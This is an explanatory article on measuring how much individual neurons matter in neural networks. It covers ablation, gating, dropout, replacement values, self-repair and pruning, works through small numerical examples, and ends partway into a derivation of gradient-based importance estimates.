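# Neuron saliency: measuring how much individual units matter in a neural network with ablation, gradients and dropout

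## What a neuron is and what it means to switch one off

Neuron saliency is how much a neural network's performance depends on a single internal unit. The direct way to measure it is to set one unit's output to zero in a trained network, run the network again on the same data, and record how much worse (or occasionally better) it performs. Researchers first did this in the late 1980s on networks with a handful of units, and they now study the same question in language models with hundreds of thousands.

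An artificial neural network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, into output numbers, such as a probability for each thing the picture might show. Between the input and the output are layers of hidden units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds up the products and an adjustable constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function has to be non-linear because a stack of layers that only took weighted sums would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

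### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$
$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2 + 1)$$

The output is $\hat{y} = h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 + 2\,h_3$. For the input (1, 2) the three sums are 2, 1 and −2, so the activations are 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 2.5.

Suppose the right answer was 3. The loss is a number that grows with the error, and here we can use the squared difference, $(2.5 - 3)^2 = 0.25$. Classifiers and language models mostly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. In either case, we average the loss over many examples.

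Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights slightly, using the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number. The standard way to compute the gradient is backpropagation, which starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is $2(\hat{y} - 3) = -1$, and works backwards by the chain rule. The weight from unit 1 to the output multiplies an activation of 2, so its slope is $-1 \times 2 = -2$. For weights further back, the chain rule also multiplies by the outgoing weight and by the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. A single backward pass computes every slope in the network.

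What counts as a unit depends on the network's architecture. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, a unit is usually one filter with its entire map of outputs. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. When people talk about a language model's neurons, they mean the hidden units of the MLP. One model in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) has 8,960 of them in each layer and 250,880 in all.

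### The gate

To switch a unit off, attach a multiplier to its output. With a gate $g_i$ on each unit, the small network becomes

$$\hat{y} = g_1 h_1 + 0.5\,g_2 h_2 + 2\,g_3 h_3.$$

The loss is now a function of the gates, $L(g_1, \dots, g_N)$ for a network with $N$ hidden units. The intact network is $L(1, \dots, 1)$. Removing unit $i$ means setting $g_i$ to 0 and leaving everything else, weights included, exactly as it was. (Zero is one replacement value among several; the unit's average activation is another.) For the input (1, 2) the arithmetic comes out like this:

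| Unit | Activation | Output without the unit | Loss without the unit | Rise in loss | Slope of the loss in the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.00 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Backpropagation computes the slopes in the last column, handling each gate like any other number in the network. A slope of −2 means that lowering gate 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.02. Reversing the slope's sign gives an estimate of how much removing the unit entirely would change the loss. Here the estimate ranks the units correctly but is off by a factor of three for the largest effect.

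Unit 3 looks useless only because of the input chosen. At (−1, −1), its sum is 3 and the other two units output 0, so it supplies the network's whole output. An importance score therefore needs to be an average over a representative set of data.

An experimenter can set several gates at once. A mask is a list with a zero or a one for each unit, so a network of $N$ units has $2^N$ possible masks. The network above has eight, and a network of twenty units has over a million. One of the toy studies in Hobson (2022), *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, uses a twenty-unit network. Hobson fed the mask in as an extra input alongside the data, so that the same program could switch units off and take gradients with respect to the gates.

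### Dropout, and random masks on a finished network

Random masks are better known as a training method. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits accidental patterns in a small training set. Each time a training example was presented, every hidden unit had a 0.5 probability of being left out. A unit therefore could not rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, and had to compute something useful alongside many different sets of units. On the MNIST test set of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout combined with a cap on the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

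*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives each unit a random gate that equals 1 with probability $p$, the keep probability, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each unit's activation by its gate leaves a thinned network. Each training step computes the loss and its gradient on this network and changes the weights slightly, then the next example gets new gates. All the thinned networks share one set of weights.

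After training, every unit stays on, so each layer would receive more input than it did in training. To compensate, Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each unit's outgoing weights by $p$. In the small network above, with $p = 0.5$ for each hidden unit, the average output over all eight masks is 1.25, and the full network with halved outgoing weights also gives 1.25. Baldi and Sadowski (2014) showed in *The dropout learning algorithm* that this agreement is exact for linear units, such as the output unit here, and approximate in deep non-linear networks.

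Current software makes the correction during training instead. The module documented in PyTorch's *Dropout* scales the surviving activations up by $1/(1-p)$ and does nothing at evaluation. Here $p$ is the probability that a unit is switched off, not the probability that it is kept.

One can freeze the weights of a trained network, run it under a random mask, record the loss, and repeat with other masks. Comparing the runs in which a given unit was on with those in which it was off gives an estimate of how much that unit matters. This method relies only on what Baldi and Sadowski call the "static" properties of dropout, which hold for a fixed set of weights, and not on the "dynamic" ones, which concern learning. Hinton and colleagues came close to it in 2012, when they remarked that one could tune each unit's own dropout probability by comparing average performance on held-out data with average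 performance when that unit is present.

The distinction matters in practice because many of the networks people most want to measure were trained without dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace the decline in dropout from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and then to no reported use in LLaMA. A large language model typically goes through its training text once, so it has little chance to overfit. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT and two sizes of the Pythia model with and without dropout, the versions without it performed better. Interest has moved partly to coarser variants, and *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) examines the random skipping of whole layers. One can still apply random masks to the units of a model trained without dropout. But the model was never trained with half its units missing, so some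 of the damage will reflect the unfamiliar condition rather than the importance of any particular unit.

### Where the word "saliency" comes from

In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, asked how one might tell whether a unit serves an important function. The obvious place to look is the size of its outgoing weights, and they gave several reasons why that fails. The effects of large weights can cancel. The units downstream may be saturated, so that more input hardly moves them, or may themselves have little influence. And a unit whose activity barely varies does nothing that a constant could not do. What one really wants to know, they argued, is how well the network does with the unit and without it. They defined the relevance of unit $i$ accordingly:

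$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without unit } i} - E_{\text{with unit } i},$$

where $E$ is the error on the training set.

One of their toy tasks shows that the effect of removing an input can differ from what its weight suggests. The network had four inputs. The first alone determined the answer, and the second had a correlation of 0.6 with the answer. Training gave the first input an average weight of 3.15 and the second 1.23. Yet removing the first raised the error by 5.36, while removing any one of the others barely changed it.

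The gate comes from the same paper, where Mozer and Smolensky called it the unit's "attentional strength". They noted that its value never has to change from 1, which made it "just a bit of notational convenience" for taking a derivative. They needed the derivative because measuring relevance directly takes a full pass through the data for every unit. The language model with 250,880 neurons would need that many passes.

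In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky called their toy task "the cue salience problem", but they called the quantity relevance. Saliency in the present sense appears the following year in *Optimal Brain Damage*, where Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined a parameter's saliency as the change in the training objective that results from deleting it. Their parameters were weights, the individual connections between units, and they cited Mozer and Smolensky's gating coefficients among earlier methods. By 1995 Mache was using "saliency" for the 1988 measure of units in *Skeletonization*, a page of software documentation. Relevance, importance and saliency have been near-synonyms in this field ever since.

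A saliency map marks which pixels of an input image most affected a network's output. The classic method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. This scores parts of one input, whereas neuron saliency scores parts of the network, normally over a whole data set. The same mathematics is easy to apply to neurons, though. Connectome Interpreter's *Saliency*, the documentation of a tool for modelling the fruit fly's brain, credits the input version to Simonyan and others in 2014 and extends it to gradients with respect to any neuron in the model.

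### Why anyone wants the number

Researchers first switched off units to make networks smaller. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network, removed the least relevant unit, retrained, and repeated the process. On one logical task, networks that had four hidden units from the start failed to learn in 17% of runs, while networks trimmed from eight hidden units to four never failed. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 60% of the weights of a network that read handwritten digits, and after retraining its performance was almost unchanged.

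Saliency is a weaker guide to pruning than its long use would suggest. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained some 37,000 models to compare the loss immediately after pruning with performance after retraining. The two were almost uncorrelated for ResNet-56, a modest image classifier by current standards, and for larger models. Saliency is measured with the network's weights frozen, but retraining changes the weights, and the remaining units can compensate for the ones removed.

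Others want to find the parts responsible for a particular behaviour, so they replace the overall loss with a score on one narrow task. A common choice is subject-verb agreement, where a language model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that roughly a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control this choice. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes even smaller groups of neurons. One, for the plural ending "-s", has nine neurons spread over seven layers, few enough that the experimenters could test every subset.

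A more basic doubt is whether single neurons are a sensible thing to study at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed that it would be "very convenient" if each neuron corresponded to one recognisable feature of the input. Many researchers believe that features are instead spread across neurons, and they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations in units that are easier to interpret. Arora and colleagues dispute that this step is necessary. They found that circuits of plain neurons could be about as small as circuits of autoencoder features when built from the activations inside the MLP. Neuron circuits built from the MLP's output were a hundred times larger.

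Removal experiments bear on the dispute because they don't require anyone to interpret the neuron first. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image networks, the easily interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than the confusing ones. In the language model with 250,880 neurons, removing one typically had a smaller effect than numerical rounding. That need not contradict the finding that a hundred neurons control verb agreement. The agreement score measures something far narrower than loss over long stretches of reasoning text, and if several units do the same work, removing any one of them does little harm even when removing them all would do severe damage.

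## Defining importance and measuring it by removing neurons one at a time

Leave-one-out importance is Mozer and Smolensky's relevance under a newer name: the rise in loss when one unit is off and all the others stay on. In terms of the gates, for unit $i$ it is

$$I_i = L(g_i = 0,\ \text{all other gates } 1) - L(\text{all gates } 1).$$

A positive value means that the unit helps, and a negative one means that the network does better without it. The experimenter still has to choose which score to use as $L$, which data to average over, whether helpful and harmful effects may cancel, and what value to pass on in place of the missing activation, and each of these choices can change the result.

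### Which score, on which data

Accuracy doesn't reflect large changes in probability far from the decision boundary, and it exaggerates tiny changes close to it. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, and turning off one unit lowers this to 0.60. The loss on that example rises from 0.05 to 0.51, but accuracy doesn't change because the right answer is still the most likely. On another example, with only two options, turning off the unit lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49. The classifier now gets this example wrong, even though the loss hardly changes.

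Overall accuracy can also obscure the importance of a unit that matters mainly for one class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. If removing a unit turns correct answers into wrong ones for half the images in one class and doesn't affect the other classes, accuracy falls by 50 percentage points on that class but by only 0.05 points overall.

Studies of language models often use a logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the first example above had only two options, its logit difference would fall from 2.94 to 0.41. This score measures only the choice between two options, such as "is" and "are". If removing a neuron lowers both logits equally and makes a third word more likely, the score stays the same and the neuron's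 measured importance is zero.

A neuron's measured importance also depends on what the damaged network's outputs are compared with. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the intact network's predictions instead of the correct answers, which most people would use. The intact network then scores perfectly by definition, so removing a unit can never improve the score. This suits a study of how a model works, but it can't show whether a neuron makes the model better at its task.

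The choice of data matters just as much. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, keep only the statements that the intact model classifies correctly, so removing a neuron can lower accuracy but can't raise it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concentrate on the 2% of words where the component under study does most to promote the right answer. Both are sensible ways to study a mechanism, but neither gives a component's average importance on ordinary text.

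Importance can be averaged with or without its sign. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 1 on half the examples and lowers it by 1 on the other half. Its average signed importance is 0, and its average absolute importance is 1. Only the signed average shows whether the neuron improves performance. The absolute average shows that the neuron affects the loss, but noise inflates it because random fluctuations no longer cancel when their signs are dropped.

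### What to put in the neuron's place

Closing a gate replaces the activation with zero. This is convenient, but zero isn't necessarily neutral. Take a unit that outputs 2 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half, and feeds a linear output with a weight of 1. All it contributes about any particular input is which half the input belongs to. Zeroing it also takes away a constant 3, on which the rest of the network has come to depend. If $h$ is the activation, $\bar{h}$ its mean, $w$ the outgoing weight and $a$ the replacement value, the average squared change in the output is

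$$w^2\left[\mathrm{Var}(h) + (\bar{h} - a)^2\right].$$

The variance here is 1, so replacing the activation with zero gives 1 + 9 = 10, and replacing it with the mean gives 1. The unit is therefore ten times as important under the first convention as under the second. A third common choice, resampling, uses the unit's activation on another randomly chosen input. This gives 2, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance.

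Replacing a unit's output with its mean is equivalent to deleting the unit and adding its average contribution to the next layer's biases. A unit with a constant output therefore has zero importance, which is consistent with Mozer and Smolensky's view of such units.

In this linear example the mean is also the least damaging constant, but in a deep network it need not be. Li and Janson therefore search for the best one. If $M(X)$ is the intact network's output on input $X$, and $M_a(X)$ is the output with the unit held at $a$, their optimal ablation uses

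$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big).$$

Gradient descent improves the replacement constant, starting from the mean. The resulting importance can never exceed the figure from zero, mean or resample ablation, because any replacement chosen independently of the input is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and the average loss over a set of constants cannot be lower than the loss from the best one.

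The choice of replacement value matters because a replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of whatever information the unit's activation carried about this particular input. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value itself, which may make the input look like a different one or combine with the remaining activations in a way that never occurred in training. Training adjusted the later layers only for combinations that did occur, so their response to a new one may be erratic for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, so any harm beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

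The excess is large in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Li and Janson tested the model on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". They ablated whole MLP layers and attention heads (the parallel channels that make up an attention layer), not single neurons. For the median component, the optimal-ablation figure was 11.1% of the zero-ablation figure, so most of what zero ablation measured was damage caused by inserting the zero. The optimal-ablation figure was 33.0% of the mean-ablation figure and 17.7% of the resample-ablation figure.

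Rankings were less affected. Li and Janson compared them with a reference ranking, which measured importance by swapping in activations from the same sentence with different names, keeping most of the context consistent. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. Mean ablation may be good enough for someone who only needs a ranking, particularly as optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for every unit.

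In a well-known study, however, setting units to their means did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks that classified small photographs. Because of this result, they used zero in all their other experiments. They noted that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes is likely to hurt performance drastically, and in a ReLU network the mean may well be such a value. Suppose a unit outputs 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth. Its mean is 1, a value it never produces, and holding it there makes the feature look faintly present in every image. If a hundred feature maps are held at their means at once, the next layer receives a weak signal from all of them, whatever the image contains. This explanation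 is plausible, but Morcos and colleagues did not test it.

If it is right, the most frequent value should make a good replacement. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama tested this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) on four transformers: two that predict the next word, one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and one that classifies images (ViT). They removed a random half of the neurons inside the attention layers and measured the percentage of correct predictions.

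| Model | Intact | Most frequent value | Mean | Zero | Value from another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0–29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9–27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1–24.8 |
| ViT Base | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Replacing activations with their most frequent value did the least damage in the three text models, though only by small margins. Attention neurons have no ReLU and most of their activations are close to zero, so the first three replacements are often nearly the same number. Resampling did far worse here than in the GPT-2 study. One likely reason is that Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement activations from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, which look nothing like the inputs under test.

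A zero can even act as a strong false signal. Imagine a neuron that outputs 3 when a statement is true and 1 when it is false. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement $v$ on a scale, which they call the dose:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and $\Delta$ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on this one. The normal activation has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0, and the opposite statement's activation −1. For the true statement, $\Delta$ is −2 and replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −2. So zeroing this neuron pushes the network towards "false" harder than an actual false statement would. For the false statement the dose is +2, and the supposed removal doubles the correct signal. Mean ablation stays close to neutral on average but can land far from it on individual pairs with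 a small contrast.

### The procedure, and what it costs

Once the experimenter has made these choices, the measurement is simple:

1. Freeze the weights and turn off anything random, including dropout.
2. Run the intact network on the test set and store its score on every example.
3. Override one unit's output with the replacement value, run the same examples, and store the scores again.
4. Subtract the first set of scores from the second, example by example, and average the differences.
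5. Restore the unit and go back to step 3 with the next one.

Removing neurons one at a time takes one pass through the data per neuron, so the computing time adds up quickly. Google's Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized language model, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 42 layers, or 602,112 in all. If one pass takes a minute, a single layer takes ten days and the whole model takes 418. Removing a neuron in layer 30 cannot affect layers 1 to 29, so storing the earlier activations saves about half the work on average. Running the passes on many machines also shortens the wait. But the total computation still grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and measuring each one precisely requires a large test set.

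### How much of the score is noise

Suppose that removing a neuron makes 40 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, a net loss of 10. If the removal had no real effect on accuracy, each of the 70 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way. The net change would then be the sum of 70 independent terms, each +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{70} \approx 8.4$. A net loss of 10 is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time, so this result is not good evidence that the neuron helps.

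The loss of ten answers is exact for that test set, and repeating the run would give ten again. The standard error estimates how much the loss would vary across new test sets of the same size from the same source. If the test set had 10,000 examples, it would take about 28,000 at the same rates to put the effect two standard errors from zero.

Using the same examples for both runs makes the standard error of the difference much smaller, because most examples are easy or hard for both versions of the network and pairing removes that shared variation. If the experimenter had tested the intact and damaged networks on two separate sets of 10,000 examples, and accuracy was about 90%, the standard error would have been about 42 answers. Pairing also helps with the loss, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-example differences divided by the square root of the number of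 examples. With text, neighbouring words are not independent, so it is safer to average within each document first and treat documents as the examples.

Testing many neurons also produces false positives. If all 602,112 neurons in Gemma-2-9B were useless, a 5% significance test would still flag about 30,000 of them. Some neurons at the top of any ranking will be there partly by chance, and their scores will tend to shrink on new data. Remeasuring only the top few hundred on new examples takes much less compute than measuring every neuron.

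Resampling adds randomness, because the measured effect depends on which other input supplied the activation. For this reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew activations from 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect*, and found that the effect varied substantially from prompt to prompt.

### Two neurons doing the same job

More data can't fix the main weakness of leave-one-out importance. Suppose two units do identical work, and either one is enough. With a gate on each, the loss is

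$$L = (1 - g_1)(1 - g_2).$$

| Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the two units has an importance of 0 when removed alone, but the two together have an importance of 1. Deleting every unit with a score of zero would therefore badly damage the network.

The opposite error occurs when two units work in series and the result needs both, so that $L = 1 - g_1 g_2$. Removing either unit or both raises the loss by 1, so the individual scores add up to 2, twice the damage the pair can do. The interaction between the units is the increase in loss from removing both minus the sum of the increases from removing each alone. It is +1 for the duplicates and −1 for the pair in series. Leave-one-out scores contain no information about it. Measuring it for every pair of neurons in Gemma-2-9B would take about 181 billion runs, and larger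 groups have interactions of their own. Averaging over many random sets of missing units includes these effects with fewer runs.

Real models contain such groups. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had found three attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backups that can do the same. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logit for "Mary" was 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Removing all three primary heads changed this difference by only 0.28. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

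Gong and colleagues also proved that the problem goes beyond leave-one-out scores. They constructed a network containing a perfectly dormant backup and a component that does nothing. In the intact network, the two have identical activations, gradients and single-removal effects, so no score computed from those quantities can distinguish them. Their behavior differs only after the experimenter removes the primary components.

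One remedy is to remove the primary set, measure every other component's importance again, and rank components by how much it has grown. A backup's importance should grow from almost nothing, while an irrelevant component's should stay at zero. Gong and colleagues judged the ranking by the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation. When they instead removed three other heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the score averaged 0.40, which indicates that the result depended on which heads they removed rather than on how much they disturbed the model.

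This only works if the primary set is already known. If the primary heads had been perfect duplicates, each would have seemed unimportant when removed alone, so there would have been no primary set to start from.

### When later layers make up for the loss

Removing a component can do less harm than expected even when it has no exact duplicate. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the final logits depend on that total. One can therefore calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct word while everything else stays fixed. If later components didn't react, removing the component would lower the logit by that amount.

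McGrath and colleagues compared the two figures in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. Removing a layer usually did less damage than its direct effect implied. They had expected more damage, since removal might also break later components. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower the favoured word's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They named the first change the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, and both changes are usually called self-repair.

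This model's developers trained it without any form of dropout, so dropout cannot be the cause here. Earlier researchers had proposed dropout as the cause, which is plausible because it trains a network to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after removing single attention heads rather than whole layers, on ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and irregular. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one word and larger than the head's original effect on the next, in which case the model did better without the head.

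Some of this compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than backups. Before computing the logits, a transformer's final LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and the other contributions to the logits grow. Say the contributions to a logit add up to 10, the head supplies 0.5 of that, and removing it shrinks the divisor by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 / 0.98, or about 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Because zero ablation shrinks the stream most, they recommend avoiding it or freezing the divisor during the experiment.

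The rest of the repair involves individual neurons. When Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head just before the last MLP layer, a few neurons in that layer often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been offsetting the head's effect, and they offset less once the head was removed.

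Ahmad and colleagues make this the centre of their account. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the answer's logit margin. They then moved those neurons step by step along the dose scale and measured how 81 downstream components responded. A backup that wakes up when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Instead, most responses followed a straight line:

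$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the right answer. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight, because it opposes the main signal in the intact model and eases off as that signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 went from −2.1 to +3.9 over the full range of doses. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at two others that played no part in the fit. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the effect here, but swapping a neuron's activation for its opposite need not shrink the stream as deletion does.

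The two explanations have different consequences for leave-one-out importance. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the correct logit and a counterweight responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the neuron lowers the logit by 0.3, which is its true net contribution, while its direct effect of 1 is misleading. If a dormant backup takes over instead, removing the neuron barely changes the logit, even though the intact network was relying on it.

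It is still unclear which of the two is more common. The evidence for straight lines comes from one true-or-false task, and from components that Ahmad and colleagues picked because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The same analysis covered ten heads in GPT-2 small's name-copying task, and the seven that followed the law were all counterweights. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that task as dormant, but their method compares only two states, with the primary heads present and with them removed, so it cannot distinguish a gradual release from a sudden switch.

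Components often oppose each other in unmodified models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to partly cancel what the previous one had added, mainly in the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. In OLMo 7B, whose developers published intermediate versions, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. The pattern was missing from GPT-2, so it cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

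Self-repair does not seem to be limited to language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) describes it in models that make predictions from tables of data. Skipping a middle or late layer lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers. In all but one of the models, later layers could not make up for the loss of an early one.

### Enough to flip a decision, but not needed for it

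Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a contrasting input. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that even if patching one component flips the model's decision, the decision need not depend on that component, and removing it need not flip the decision.

The proof assumes that each component adds its own term to a score, and that the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $\alpha_i(A)$ and $\alpha_i(B)$ be component $i$'s activations on two inputs, and $\beta_i$ its weight in the score. Patching the component from A into B changes B's score by

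$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)],$$

whereas ablating it to zero changes the score by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

The first quantity is a contrast between two inputs, the second is a level on one of them, and neither limits the other.

Khemais's construction works for any number of components from two upwards. With three, let the score be $0.5 + \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3$, where a positive score means answer A and a negative score means answer B. Every activation is 1 on input A, which gives a score of 3.5, and −0.5 on input B, which gives −1.

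| Change made while the network processes input B | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B |
| Patch any one component from input A | 0.5 | A |
| Set any one component to zero | −0.5 | B |
| Set all three to zero | 0.5 | A |

Patching any one of the three components flips the decision, but ablating any one of them does not. Someone with only the patching results would call all three decisive, while someone with only the ablation results would call them all dispensable. The components' effects simply add up in this network, with no self-repair.

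The two experiments in the table differ in the value they substitute for the activation. Patching puts in 1 and ablation puts in 0. Substituting the pair's mean of 0.25 would give a score of −0.25, which is still answer B. Khemais presents the result as a difference between changing activations and changing weights, but he also proves that, for a single component, overwriting the activation and making the matching edit to the weights have identical effects on the rest of the network. The reverse mismatch is just as easy to construct. If a component has the same large activation on both inputs, patching it has no effect, but zero ablation has a large one.

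The assumption that components add up fails in a real transformer, because removing an attention head also changes the input to the MLP that follows it. Khemais derives a formula for the resulting error and finds the predicted mismatch in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching one component more than reproduced the contrasting answer, yet removing it left most answers correct.

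### Does the cheapest removal leave the best network?

Pruning is a practical test of importance scores. Oracle pruning removes whichever set of units or weights raises the training loss least, then retrains what is left. Feng and colleagues found almost no relationship between the loss after pruning and performance after retraining, using Kendall's correlation. This is the number of pairs of pruned networks that both measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a low loss after pruning perfectly predicted high accuracy after retraining, the correlation would be −1.

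They began with a digit classifier that had ten filters or neurons in each layer, small enough to test exhaustively. Across all the ways of removing two filters from its second layer, the correlation was −0.76, so the oracle was a good guide. The correlation weakened to −0.51 when they removed five filters from that layer, and to −0.14 when they removed half the filters from three layers at once. It was also weaker for harder images and for wider or deeper networks.

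In larger image classifiers the correlation was 0.02 for ResNet-56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet-18. Feng and colleagues couldn't try every set in these networks, so they drew many at random and treated the one with the lowest loss as the oracle's choice. In VGG19, 71% of the random sets led to a better network after retraining than that choice did. The figures were 25% for ResNet-56 and 37% for ResNet-18, so in those networks the oracle's choice still beat most random sets. They also pruned a model that answers questions about images, cutting it from 3.1 billion parameters to 2 billion in four different ways. The version with the highest loss after pruning, 1.35, finished with an average score of 76.70 on five benchmarks, and the version with the lowest, 1.16, finished with 76.28. Four versions are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the oracle becomes more reliable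 in larger models.

The unit or set whose removal raises the loss least before retraining is often not the best one to remove if the network will be retrained. Feng and colleagues found that results after a fraction of the full retraining predicted the final results much better than results from before retraining. Choosing what to remove by the immediate change in loss works better when there is no retraining. They point to methods that prune a finished language model without retraining it, in which criteria derived from the change in loss beat deleting the smallest weights.

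## Estimating importance from a single gradient

A gradient gives an importance estimate for every unit from one forward and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes. If a forward pass through Gemma-2-9B takes one minute, estimating the importance of all its neurons takes about three minutes, compared with 418 days to remove them one at a time. The estimate is less accurate than removal because the gradient only measures how the loss responds when a unit becomes slightly weaker, and the estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the unit is gone.

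### From the slope to a score

Let $L(g)$ be the loss when one unit's gate is at $g$ and all the other gates are at 1. The unit's leave-one-out importance is $L(0) - L(1)$. Mozer and Smolensky started from the definition of the slope at $g = 1$, which is the limit of

$$\frac{L(\gamma) - L(1)}{\gamma - 1}$$

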